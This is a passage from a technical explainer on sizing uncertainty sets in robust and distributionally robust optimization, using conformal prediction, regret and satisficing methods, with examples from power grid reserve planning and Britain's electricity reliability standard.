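Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's two robust antennas withstood the same errors, but the one protected by a box performed worse. A box allows every error to be at its worst at once, and that design let through a level of 0.110, compared with 0.065 for the design protected by an ellipsoid.

A set of the wrong shape may give no useful protection at any size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one given load. A different load only one-hundredth as large made it give way 17 times as much. Planning for a heavier version of the same load would not have helped, because for a fixed weight of bars, the same truss is also the stiffest under twice the load. They instead expanded the set of loads they designed for to include small loads at all the joints. The new truss gave way only 0.2% more under the main load, and hardly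 more than that under any load in the set.

Protecting a decision with an ambiguity set of one shape can even reduce its protection against a set of another shape. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a shop orders stock at 2 per unit, sells it at 10, loses whatever is left over and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Demand is usually around 10 but occasionally runs to 100 or more. The paper compares an unprotected order with orders protected by two ambiguity sets, a "budgeted" set and a chi-square ball. The budgeted set allows the probability of any outcome to rise by up to 45%, which makes it the set behind CVaR at α = 69%. It is different from Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted set. The profits below follow from the paper's cost formula.

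| Protection | Order | Profit if demand is 5 | Profit if demand equals the order | Profit if demand is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2 | 192 | −912 |
| Budgeted | 18 | 14 | 144 | −984 |
| Chi-square | 44 | −38 | 352 | −672 |

CVaR at 69% leaves out the best 31% of days, which are mostly days of good sales. A smaller order suits the remaining days but makes a rare rush more expensive. The chi-square ball adds weight to each outcome in proportion to how far its cost lies above the average, so the rare rush counts heavily and the order grows. By the chi-square measure, which is the spread of the cost, the CVaR order is less robust than an order chosen with no protection. A manager who responded to a costly rush by asking for "more robustness" could get a smaller order or a larger one, depending on which uncertainty set the software used.

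### Whether to err on the large side

For the even city with its coin-toss odds, the average cost per hour, including shortages, is lowest at a reserve of 28 MW.

| Reserve (MW) | Average cost (€ per hour) |
|---|---|
| 18 | 873 |
| 28 | 315 |
| 38 | 381 |
| 100 | 1,000 |

Buying 10 MW too little reserve costs an extra €558 an hour, while buying 10 MW too much costs an extra €66, because a missing megawatt costs 500 times as much as a spare one. But a reserve can be so large that it costs more than one that is 10 MW too small, as Soyster's 100 MW does.

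Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, give a more general reason to prefer some protection to none. The nominal decision maximizes the average result, so a small change in the decision hardly lowers that average. The same change can reduce the variance substantially, because the variance is usually not at its minimum there. For a small size δ, the variance falls roughly in proportion to δ, and the average only in proportion to δ². In their portfolio of ten assets, estimated from 50 months of data, modest protection cut the variance by 42% and the expected utility by 0.07%.

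The argument covers only small sizes and smooth problems. In the portfolio example, sets with the conventional 90% to 99% confidence produced decisions at the very cautious end of the range. The shop's costs are not smooth, and even a small chi-square ball lowered its expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3 and the paper's measure of spread from 211 to 190. The much larger ball that led to the order of 44 lowered expected profit to 3.3 but the spread only to 186.

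Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a large uncertainty budget. An operator that has bought too much reserve can buy less next year, but it may not be able to undo a collapse. Average cost is also a poor guide when the first failure ends operation, because no good hours follow to make up for it. An operator that looks only at its own record will tend to cut reserve too far, because it sees unneeded reserve on every bill, while a reserve that fails once in 62,000 hours goes seven years between shortages on average.

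This argument still leads to a definite size if the odds are reliable. Suppose any shortage would destroy the grid for good, and the operator wants a 99% chance of getting through a year without one. If the hours are independent, the operator needs 46 MW, compared with the 28 MW that minimizes average cost.

Protection uses resources, and the largest remaining risk may lie outside the model. Raising the reserve from 28 MW to 100 MW costs the operator €6.3 million a year, but more reserve would not have stopped the Iberian blackout, which was a voltage problem. An operator that spends its safety budget on reserve has less for voltage control, and its reserve calculation will show a lower risk even if the system as a whole is no safer. Inaction can also do irreversible harm. A conservationist who rejects every imported insect because it might become a pest may lose native plants to an invasive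 cactus that one of those insects could have controlled.

Under this reply, the planner must compare spending the next euro on a larger set with spending it on a hazard that the set omits. This does not justify small sizes, but when the harm is irreversible and the omitted hazard is cheap to address, the planner should add that hazard before enlarging the set, as was done for the truss.

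## Choosing the size from data

A planner with records of past cases can test different budget sizes on them before choosing one. Which size looks best depends on whether the planner scores only the average result or also considers how much results vary and how the plans fail.

### Tuning on the average result

In *cross-validation*, the planner divides the records into, say, five parts. For each candidate size, the planner computes a decision from four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for scoring. The planner then picks the size with the best average score. In the *bootstrap*, the planner instead draws a new data set of the same length at random from the records, allowing repeats. The planner computes a decision from the new data set and scores it on the original records.

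Gotoh and colleagues ran the bootstrap version on their portfolio problem, with ten industry groups of US stocks and 50 monthly returns from 1968 to 1972. Every positive size gave lower average utility than a size of zero. This is surprising because 50 months is very little data for estimating how ten assets move together, so one would expect protection to help. On another problem, diagnosing breast cancer from 569 patient records, the search selected a positive size, but the average score improved by only 1.1%. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* likewise warns that protection may not improve the average, and that any gain is likely to be small.

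Gotoh and colleagues explain why a planner who scores only the average result misses the main benefit of protection, which is a smaller spread of results. A decision fitted to a few records varies from sample to sample, and this variation lowers the average. Protection can increase or reduce the variation, and reducing it raises the average slightly. This effect on the average is inversely proportional to the number of records. Protection also moves the decision away from the one with the best average.

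### Trading the average against the spread

Gotoh and colleagues let the worst case range over all reweightings of the records, but charge each one for its divergence from the records. The charge falls as the size δ grows. For a reward $f(x)$ and a small δ, with the divergence scaled like relative entropy, the robust objective is

$$\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[f(x)]+\frac1\delta D_\phi(Q,\hat P)\Big\}\approx \mathbb E[f(x)]-\frac{\delta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[f(x)].$$

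The variance appears because shifting weight toward bad results lowers the average most when the results are widely spread.

A one-dimensional case shows why a little protection lowers the average reward only slightly. A small move $t$ from the nominal decision, in the right direction, lowers the average reward by about $at^2/2$ and the variance by about $bt$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The best compromise is $t=\delta b/2a$, which lowers the variance by $\delta b^2/2a$ and the average by $\delta^2b^2/8a$. Halving δ therefore halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss of average reward to a quarter.

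The grid operator's costs follow the same pattern, although they are not smooth. Under the coin-toss odds, raising the reserve from the cheapest level, 28 MW, to 30 MW increases the average cost by 0.8% and cuts the variance of the hourly cost by 53%.

To choose δ, Gotoh and colleagues draw many bootstrap data sets, compute a decision from each one for every δ, and plot the mean and variance of the rewards those decisions earn on the original data. In the portfolio problem, the 42% cut in variance with a 0.07% loss of expected utility came at a δ of 3. They consider values from 2 to 5 reasonable, because beyond 5 each further reduction in variance gives up more expected utility. Ambiguity sets with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence correspond to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, so an investor who chooses among those levels will end up far above the reasonable range.

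The pattern held when Gotoh and colleagues applied the portfolios to three later 50-month periods, ending in March 1985. In each, a larger δ reduced both the variance and the average, and the high-confidence portfolios had substantially lower utility.

Even with the curve, the planner must choose the size by deciding how much average reward to give up. The curve is built from new combinations of recorded months, so it cannot include a month worse than any on record. The right measure of spread also depends on the ambiguity set. For total variation, it is the gap between the highest and lowest cost rather than the variance, according to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If protection takes away too much average reward at every size, the paper suggests changing the system, for example by arranging for a shop to return unsold stock.

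### Conformal prediction

The bootstrap curve is an estimate and has no guarantee. *Conformal prediction* uses past forecast errors to build a set that is guaranteed to contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. The usual version has four steps.

1. Fit a forecasting model to one part of the records.
2. Compute a score for each of $n$ other records, the *calibration cases*. The score could be the amount by which demand exceeded the forecast.
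3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-m)\rceil$, where $m$ is the permitted miscoverage.
4. Include in the set every outcome whose score is no higher than this threshold.

With 99 calibration hours and a permitted miscoverage of 5%, the operator takes the 95th smallest excess and buys that much reserve. If the hours are exchangeable, the next hour's excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the reserve at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of demand and any forecasting model, although a bad model produces a large set.

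*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the planner might have drawn. A particular set of 99 hours may contain unusually few bad ones. If scores vary continuously and the hours are independent, the operator's true miscoverage has a 44% chance of being above 5%. To be 95% confident that it is at most 5%, the operator needs the 98th smallest excess, which is the second largest on record.

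The guarantee also averages over different kinds of hours. If one hour in ten falls on a hot afternoon and every failure happens in those hours, 5% miscoverage overall means the reserve fails in half of them. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible without further assumptions.

### Certifying every size

Conformal prediction still leaves the planner to pick the 5%. Zhou and Zhu reverse the procedure. They take a size as given and calculate how much risk it carries. For any loss between zero and a known maximum $B$, their estimate is

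$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times\text{average loss on the calibration cases}+\frac{B}{n+1}.$$

The estimate is the average loss over $n+1$ cases if the unseen case has the largest possible loss, $B$. When the cases are exchangeable, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true expected loss. For miscoverage, $B$ is 1, so three misses in 99 cases give an estimate of 4%.

Zhou and Zhu apply the formula to both miscoverage and regret, the gap between the cost of the decision and the best cost in hindsight. Suppose the operator has 99 recorded hours. The excess averaged 4 MW, counting hours below forecast as zero, and it rose above 20 MW only twice, to 22 and 24 MW. The operator could set $B$ to €499,000 for all sizes, which is the regret from buying no reserve when the excess is 100 MW. It could instead calculate the largest possible regret for each size separately, because the proof treats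 one size at a time.

| Size (MW) | Certified miscoverage | Average regret on record (€) | Certified regret, one $B$ (€) | Certified regret, separate $B$ (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 463 | 5,448 | 4,450 |
| 24 | 1% | 200 | 5,188 | 3,990 |
| 30 | 1% | 260 | 5,247 | 3,750 |
| 100 | 1% | 960 | 5,940 | 960 |

With one $B$, the lowest certified regret is at 24 MW, the largest excess on record. With separate bounds, it is at 100 MW, which is full protection. The observed averages are the same in both columns, but 99 cases are too few to outweigh a possible loss of several hundred thousand euros. If the averages stayed the same, 30 MW would have a lower certified regret than 100 MW only after about 500 hours.

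The planner can plot certified miscoverage against certified regret and choose a point on the resulting curve. Zhou and Zhu first remove any size that is worse than another on both measures, as 20 MW is here. They warn that choosing a point invalidates its certificate, because the chosen size may have done well on those cases by luck. To correct for this, they draw the curve from one half of the data and recalculate the chosen point on the other half. An operator who keeps 49 of the 99 hours for this second step can certify a miscoverage of 2% at best.

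Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four small simulated problems: a linear program, stock ordering, a portfolio and a shortest path. With ten calibration cases and equal weight on miscoverage and regret, it selected sizes close to the best trade-off. Three rules with a 5% miscoverage target had much higher regret. That comparison favors the new method because the three rules don't account for regret. They did well when only miscoverage counted. The simulations also didn't include the difficulty shown in the table. In the stock-ordering problem, for example, demand was always between 1 and 3 units, so no single loss could be hundreds of times the average.

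In a further test, the correction rarely changed the selected size, because with a single $B$ it adds the same amount to the estimate for every size and leaves their ranking unchanged. It did improve the reported risk estimates, which were at least as high as the true risk in every trial, while the uncorrected averages were that high in no more than half. The method needs a true maximum loss. When Zhou and Zhu used the largest loss in a sample of 30 instead, part of the estimated curve fell below the true one.

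### Calibrating regret and learning the shape

When an uncertainty set is built from forecast errors, a large error that leaves the best decision unchanged counts for more than a small error that reverses it. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) therefore uses regret as the conformal score. With 99 past cases, the nominal decision's next regret will be no larger than the 95th smallest past regret at least 95% of the time.

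This method certifies the nominal decision but cannot help the planner find a better one. Suppose the forecast favors route A over route B. The cases in which A has low regret include every case in which B takes longer, however much longer it takes. B's worst-case regret over these cases is therefore infinite, so the planner always keeps A. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by calibrating SPO+, an upper bound on regret, which keeps the worst-case regret of every alternative finite.

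They tested the method on a problem of choosing among 20 divisible items of uncertain value, with 10% permitted miscoverage.

| Method | Average regret | Average regret in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.6 | 60.6 |
| Set built from regret | 11.1 | 52.6 |
| Box built from forecast errors | 8.8 | 64.4 |
| Ball built from forecast errors | 20.0 | 77.0 |

The regret-based set reduced the worst regrets by 13% but raised the average regret by almost half. The box and the ball made both worse than they were with no protection, although their coverage was close to the 90% target. Those two methods minimize worst-case cost, not regret, but Zhao and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when all the methods had the same objective.

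Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, also learn the shape of the set, by searching for flat-sided sets that give a low worst-case cost. They then set the size on separate data. This kept coverage near the 90% target, while reusing the same data could push coverage below it. Setting the size separately also uses up data, and when Chen and colleagues left too few cases for this step, the size became unstable and coverage could again fall below the target. Sets with a smaller volume did not consistently lead to better decisions.

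### When future cases differ from past ones

Cross-validation, the bootstrap and conformal methods all assume that future cases will resemble the recorded ones. Future hours may not resemble the operator's 99 recorded hours, even if nothing about the city changes. If the recorded hours are consecutive, they cover about four days, which may all have been mild.

A small change matters most when the permitted failure rate is low. Suppose the excess follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and new heat pumps raise its average by 2 MW. A reserve that used to fail in 5% of hours now fails in 7.4%. One that used to fail in 0.1% of hours now fails in 0.19%, almost twice as often.

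Long and colleagues show how to allow for such a change if the planner can put an upper limit on its size. If no score moves by more than 2 MW, adding 2 MW to the threshold restores the guarantee. If instead 1% of future hours may be completely unlike past ones, the operator must aim for 4% miscoverage on the old hours to keep 5% on the new ones. With 99 calibration hours, that means using the 96th smallest excess instead of the 95th. If more than 5% of future hours may be of a new kind, no threshold based on the old hours can guarantee 95% coverage. Long and colleagues suggest setting the limit from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or treating it as a robustness parameter, in which case the planner must again choose a size by judgment.

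### How many failure-free cases a rare failure rate needs

Suppose a reserve has never failed in $n$ independent hours. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{\ln\big(1/(1-p)\big)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

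Long and colleagues use the same formula for the smallest calibration set that gives a finite conformal threshold. The first three case counts below are theirs, and the last two follow from the formula.

| Failure rate to certify | Failure-free cases needed | Length of an hourly record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
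| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 342 years |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,700. A simpler conformal correction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 1.5 million cases for 0.1%. Zhou and Zhu's formula appears to need fewer because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. It gives an estimate of 1% from 99 clean cases, but with 95% confidence, those cases show only that the rate is below 3%.

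A Wasserstein radius gives a finite threshold for any number of cases, but Long and colleagues point out that proving its coverage requires facts about the distribution that planners rarely know. In practice planners tune the radius, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Confirming the 40 MW reserve's failure rate of one hour in 62,000 by counting failures alone would take 21 years of independent hours without a shortage. In that time, the city's demand would change too much for the early hours to represent the later ones. Extreme-value theory can get more information from a shorter record, but only by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

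## Choosing the size from the cost of failure, a target or regret

A planner can use data to estimate what each size costs and how often it fails, as in Zhou and Zhu's certified curve of miscoverage against regret, but must still pick a point on the curve. The planner can do this by assigning a cost to failure or by setting an acceptable cost for the decision. A newer method is to look for a single decision that performs nearly as well at every size as the best decision for that size.

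### The price of failure

A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold copies waste money and missing copies lose sales, so economists call the rule for this problem the *newsvendor rule*. It also applies to the grid operator. If reserve costs $c$ per megawatt, unserved demand costs $v$ per megawatt-hour and $D$ is the excess over forecast, a reserve of $r$ has an average hourly cost of

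$$C(r)=c\,r+v\,\mathbb E[\max(0,\,D-r)].$$

One more megawatt adds $c$ in every hour and saves $v$ in the hours when the excess is above $r$. The operator should therefore keep buying until the average saving, $v\,P(D>r)$, has fallen to $c$:

$$P(D>r^*)=\frac{c}{v}.$$

If reserve costs €10 and the penalty is €5,000, the permitted probability of a shortage is 1 in 500, the threshold that led to 28 MW under the coin-toss odds. At €5 and €10,000, the permitted probability is 1 in 2,000 and the best reserve is 32 MW. This fourfold change in the ratio moves the reserve by only 4 MW because large excesses quickly become very rare, so a rough price is good enough here. If the excess followed a power law with a tail index of 2.5, the same change would raise the reserve by 74%.

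The rule converts a judgment about harm into a permitted miscoverage, which the conformal methods take as an input. The operator still needs about 6,000 independent hours without a failure, or eight months of data, to show with 95% confidence that a reserve fails in less than 0.05% of hours.

The formula also assumes that each missing megawatt does the same harm. In the city where any shortage trips the main breaker, suppose that a blackout costs €10 million however small the shortage. The operator then has to compare the €20 price of the next 2 MW with €10 million times the resulting drop in the chance of a blackout. Under the coin-toss odds, this comparison gives 44 MW.

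### Great Britain's three hours a year

The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) applies the same rule to a whole country's generating capacity. Adding 1 MW of capacity reduces unserved energy by 1 MWh in every hour of shortage. At the best level of capacity, the yearly cost of that megawatt therefore equals the expected hours of shortage times the *value of lost load*, the harm done by each megawatt-hour not supplied:

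$$\text{hours of shortage per year}=\frac{\text{yearly cost of new capacity}}{\text{value of lost load}}=\frac{£47{,}180\text{ per MW}}{£16{,}950\text{ per MWh}}=2.78.$$

The official standard is three hours. The cost used is that of a gas turbine built to run only at peak times, assuming a 25-year life and a 7.5% return. Other reasonable inputs give results from under one hour to more than six.

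| Value of lost load (£ per MWh) | Hours at a plant cost of £31.89/kW | Hours at £47.18/kW | Hours at £66.21/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,490 (small and medium businesses) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 16,950 (weighted average) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 10,290 (households) | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

The values of lost load come from a survey by the consultancy London Economics. Respondents wanted more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one, which is common in such surveys, and the government used the higher figures. The government left out large industrial users because it assumed they could sell reductions in demand or respond to prices. Around the same time, the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed £6,000 per MWh as the price of disconnections in the electricity market. Using that figure in the formula would give 7.9 hours, although Ofgem chose it partly to limit the risk to market participants,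 not to set a reliability standard.

The British calculation also defines lost load differently when counting the hours than when valuing them. DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), written by an independent panel for the UK energy department, explains that British law counts an hour as lost load once the system operator has to start emergency measures. These measures, which include lowering the voltage, often prevent disconnections, but the value of lost load is the cost of being disconnected. Many of the three hours would therefore do less harm than the formula assumes, which suggests that it sets capacity higher than consumers' own valuations justify.

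### Losses without a price or a limit

For long outages, by contrast, the standard value of lost load is too low because it omits some of the harm they cause. *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), by the regional network company Electricity North West, therefore starts from that value and adds further household costs. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Counting the cost* found that British estimates in general are very uncertain. Different methods gave considerably different values, and the values depended heavily on the kind of outage.

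A standard based on expected hours of shortage treats 30 hours of shortage once a decade the same as three hours every year. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* warns that the three-hour standard may not reflect the new risks of a decarbonized system. The DESNZ panel thinks the risk of long shortages is greatest in a winter with several dark, windless spells, and doubts that 34 years of weather records are enough to model it.

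A planner who doesn't want to put a price on failure can start from a chosen size and use the newsvendor rule to work out the cost of failure it implies. An operator who buys 40 MW at €10 per megawatt is acting as if a lost megawatt-hour costs between about €255,000 and €620,000. Others can then judge whether that seems reasonable. The UK government reports that Ireland plans for eight hours of shortage a year, which at the British cost of capacity would imply a value of about £5,900 per MWh.

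If the loss has no upper bound, the permitted probability of failure falls to zero. The feeder operator would buy Soyster's 100 MW, and if demand had no known maximum, the operator would never stop buying. The rule also cannot be used to divide money between two hazards with unlimited losses, since any reduction in either risk would be worth any price. In practice the planner has to cap the probability of failure directly, or fix the amount to spend and buy as much protection as possible with it.

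### A target instead of a size

*Robust satisficing* starts from an acceptable cost, τ. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a simple version, in which the planner chooses the largest uncertainty set whose worst-case cost is at most τ. If the feeder operator is willing to spend €300 an hour, the largest such set has size 30 and requires a reserve of 30 MW.

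Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim (co-inventor of the budget Γ) and Minglong Zhou proposed a version in 2023 that has no set boundary. It lets the cost exceed the target, but only in proportion to how wrong the forecast $\hat p$ turns out to be:

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,p)\ \le\ \tau+k\cdot\mathrm{dist}(p,\hat p)\quad\text{for every possible }p.$$

The number $k$ is the decision's *fragility*. For the feeder operator, the distance is the excess in megawatts. With a target of €300, the best reserve is again 30 MW and $k$ is €3,500 per megawatt. The guarantee covers every excess up to 100 MW, whereas the min-max guarantee stops at 30 MW. But the guarantee is loose for most of these excesses. At 31 MW, it allows a cost of €108,800, when the actual cost would be €5,300.

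The target doesn't reflect the harm done by a shortage unless the planner sets it with that harm in mind. If the penalty were ten times higher, $k$ would also be ten times higher, but the operator would still buy 30 MW. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) sets the target relative to the cost the planner would expect if the forecast were right. A percentage of that cost can work for a business such as a delivery company, but for the feeder operator that cost is zero.

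Kurtz and Van Parys, in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that satisficing often amounts to robust optimization. They prove that if the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantity, and the sets of permitted decisions and possible outcomes are convex, then some optimal satisficing decision is also a min-max decision for some size. Under these conditions, a planner who chooses a target also implicitly chooses a size. The feeder operator's cost isn't concave in demand, but the two methods still agree in that example.

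Three supply contracts show why convexity matters. Suppose that each one's cost rises in a straight line with the error in the forecast.

| Contract | Cost if the forecast is right (€ thousand) | Cost at half the maximum error | Cost at the maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 17 |

Contract A has the lowest worst-case cost for sizes up to 60% of the maximum error, and contract B has the lowest for larger sizes, so a min-max planner never signs C. But a satisficing planner with a target of 10 does, because B misses the target even when the forecast is right, and A exceeds it by more than C does at the maximum error. So when choices are indivisible, satisficing can give a decision that min-max would not give at any size. The difference disappears if the planner can split the business between contracts. The best satisficing choice is then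 one-sixth A and five-sixths B, which is also a min-max decision at a size of 60%.

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) use this overlap in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*. They measure the forecast's error with a conformal score, so the same scale serves for reliability and fragility. They show that when the uncertainty affects only the cost, and under standard regularity conditions, targets and reliability levels lead to the same family of decisions, and $k$ equals the marginal cost of enlarging the set. Dividing $k$ by the density of past errors at the edge of the set gives the marginal cost of reliability. For example, if $k$ is €50 per megawatt and each further megawatt takes in another 2% of past errors, one more percentage point of reliability costs €25. A manager who can only say how much they are willing to spend can therefore work out how much reliability that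 buys.

*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) supports satisficing by citing experiments in which satisficing decisions dominated robust ones. It also cites experiments on prediction tasks, where satisficing generally did better after cross-validation had tuned both the target and the size. Where the theorem applies, such an advantage can't come from a better family of decisions. It may come from which values the researchers tried, or from problems and approximations outside the theorem's conditions. Tuning the target by cross-validation also gives up the method's main attraction, a target that expresses what the planner finds acceptable.

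In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) question whether the norm seems plausible only because it implicitly relies on probabilities. Meeting the target over a larger set is better if the extra cases might happen, but a planner who has no idea how likely those cases are has little reason to prefer the plan that covers more of them.

### Regret across all sizes

Britain already sets its electricity capacity partly by regret. The system operator, NESO, compares possible capacity levels across a range of scenarios and picks the level whose largest regret is lowest. It prices missing capacity at the value of lost load and spare capacity at the cost of new plant, using figures more than ten years old. According to the DESNZ panel, the result in recent years has been less than three expected hours of shortage. In 2026, NESO also added 0.4 GW to its recommendation for 2027/28 to keep reliability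 in line with earlier decisions. The minister adopted the resulting target of 5.0 GW in a letter to NESO, *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026). The official standard remains at three hours, according to *Capacity Market reset*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

The panel wants the government to reconsider the standard. It also notes that NESO has an incentive to buy somewhat too much capacity, because it would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for the excess. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position.

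NESO's regret calculation needs a list of scenarios. Kurtz and Van Parys designed *globalized adversarial regret optimization*, or GARO, for "wild" predictions, which are usually accurate but have no useful error bound. The planner can't say which size γ is right, so the method holds the decision to account at all of them. It compares the decision's worst cost at each size with the lowest worst cost that any decision could achieve at that size. The difference is called *adversarial regret*. If $W_\gamma(x)$ is the worst cost of decision $x$ over the uncertainty set of size γ, its adversarial regret is

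$$A(x,\gamma)=W_\gamma(x)-\min_{y}W_\gamma(y).$$

GARO finds the decision with the smallest α for which

$$A(x,\gamma)\le\alpha\,\varphi(\gamma)\quad\text{for every size }\gamma\text{ in a chosen range}.$$

The *rate function* φ sets how much regret is acceptable at each size. If it is constant, α is the largest adversarial regret. If the forecast's true error γ* is within the range, the cost is at most $\alpha\varphi(\gamma^*)$ more than the best guarantee available to someone who knew γ* in advance. This bound does not depend on any probabilities.

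In a simple version of their hub example, a firm wants to place a hub on a 100 km road to minimize the average squared distance to its customers. All its recorded customers live at the western end, but future ones could live anywhere along the road. The size is a Wasserstein radius, so a size of 100 km allows for every customer living at the eastern end.

| Hub, km from the western end | Adversarial regret at radius 0 (km²) | At radius 50 km | At radius 100 km |
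|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | 0 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 50 (min-max for any radius of 50 km or more) | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5 (GARO, constant rate) | 1,406 | 156 | 1,406 |

The GARO hub is not the best at any of these three radii, but it is never more than 1,406 km² behind the best hub. On a single road, it happens to match the min-max hub for a radius of 37.5 km. In the two-dimensional example that Kurtz and Van Parys calculated, the GARO hub was not a min-max hub for any radius.

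Their example also shows why they don't use ordinary regret, which compares the hub with the best one for each possible distribution of customers, including the favorable ones. The hub that minimized ordinary regret had a higher worst cost than the unprotected hub at every radius, and it also cost more when the forecast was right. Satisficing with a target 4% above the forecast cost gave the same hub as min-max with a radius of 0.1 on the scale of their map. If the map had no edge, no value of $k$ would have met the satisficing condition.

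They tested GARO on a problem of buying 50 kinds of items with uncertain costs to meet a minimum total weight, and averaged the results over 25 combinations of problem and data set. With normally distributed costs, GARO gave better combinations of average and worst-case cost than the other methods for most settings of its rate function, $(1+\gamma)^q$. Satisficing did nearly as well but was sensitive to the target. GARO's guarantees were also tighter than those of the other methods across nearly all of the test data. GARO took about six seconds to run, while the others took about one second or less.

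With heavy-tailed costs, the exponent $q$ mattered more. At $q=0$, GARO came close to the lowest worst-case cost of any method. At $q=1$ and above, it nearly matched the lowest average cost, but its worst-case costs were higher than those of most alternatives.

These experiments don't test the situation GARO was designed for. The forecast was the average of 4,000 clean records, and the test cases came from the same distribution. Kurtz and Van Parys also set the range of sizes so that the largest set held 99% of the training data. A planner has no such figure to rely on when forecasts come from an opaque model and future cases may differ from past ones.

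The user of GARO has to choose a range of sizes, a rate function and a way of measuring distance, rather than a single size. On the 100 km road, cutting the largest radius from 100 km to 50 km moves the hub from 37.5 km to 25 km. Changing the rate function moves it further. When the best achievable worst cost grows with the size, Kurtz and Van Parys suggest a rate proportional to that cost. Here that cost is zero at a radius of zero, because all the recorded customers live in one place. No regret is therefore allowed at that radius, and the hub goes back to the western end, with no protection. The guarantee is still valid, but it now ensures only that the worst cost is at most four times the best achievable.

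## How power system operators set their reserves

Grid operators solve a version of the feeder problem every day, using several kinds of reserve. Fast reserves act within seconds to stop the grid's frequency from falling when a power plant disconnects. Slower reserves take over within 10 to 30 minutes, which frees the fast ones for the next failure.

Operators set most reserve quantities using two rules. Under the *largest-single-failure rule*, the operator holds enough reserve to replace the largest plant or line that could fail. This is a budget Γ of 1 for equipment failures. If the two largest plants produce 1,400 and 1,000 MW, the operator holds 1,400 MW, and with a Γ of 2 it would hold 2,400 MW. The operator can apply this rule without probabilities, but the rule doesn't account for failures that trigger one another, as the disconnections in Spain did. Under the *percentile rule*, the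 operator collects past forecast errors and holds enough reserve to cover a chosen share of them, such as 99%, which leaves a permitted miscoverage of 1%.

Operators often calculate both amounts and hold the larger. The percentile then has no effect until its amount exceeds the largest failure.

### A budget for New England's 174 loads

Many plants take hours to start, so an operator has to decide the day before which ones will run. The usual method schedules plants for the forecast demand plus a fixed reserve. In *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (2013), Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues replaced the fixed reserve with a budgeted uncertainty set and tried it on the system of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states. The problem has the form

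$$\min_{x}\Big\{c(x)+\max_{d\in D_\Gamma}\ \min_{y\in Y(x,d)} q(y)\Big\}.$$

Here $x$ is the choice of plants to start and $c(x)$ its cost. The loads $d$ may take any values in the budgeted set $D_\Gamma$. The plants' output $y$, with running cost $q(y)$, comes last because the operator can adjust it after seeing the loads. This makes the method less cautious than one that fixes every decision in advance.

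The system had 312 generators and 174 uncertain loads. The researchers tested the schedules on 1,000 simulated loads from each test distribution. The best budgets were on the order of √174, or about 13, while full protection requires a budget of 174. Total costs were up to 5.48% lower than with the usual method and 8 to 14 times less volatile.

The simulated loads were independent of one another, which is the assumption behind the √n rule, so the test favored budgets near √174. Real forecast errors have shared causes, such as the weather. ERCOT (2026), the operator of most of the Texas grid, has a goal of 4,000 MW for the average error in its day-ahead forecast of demand minus wind and solar power. That is about 4% of its peak demand in July 2026. In a system of 174 equal and independent loads, the total would be that far off only if each load were typically off by almost 60%.

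Since 2016, ISO New England has applied a related idea by sending wind farms a "do-not-exceed" limit, the highest output that the grid can safely absorb. The operator calculates the limit by finding the widest range of wind output that the plants already running can accommodate. The flexibility of the system therefore determines the size of the uncertainty set, and the operator does not choose it in advance.

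### Four answers to one question in Europe

European operators had to choose a percentile openly in 2026. Under a new procedure, regional centers calculate a minimum reserve for each group of countries, letting one country's surplus offset another's shortage. They do this separately for surpluses and shortages:

$$\text{minimum reserve}=\max\{\text{largest failure},\ p\text{th percentile of the past year's imbalances}\}.$$

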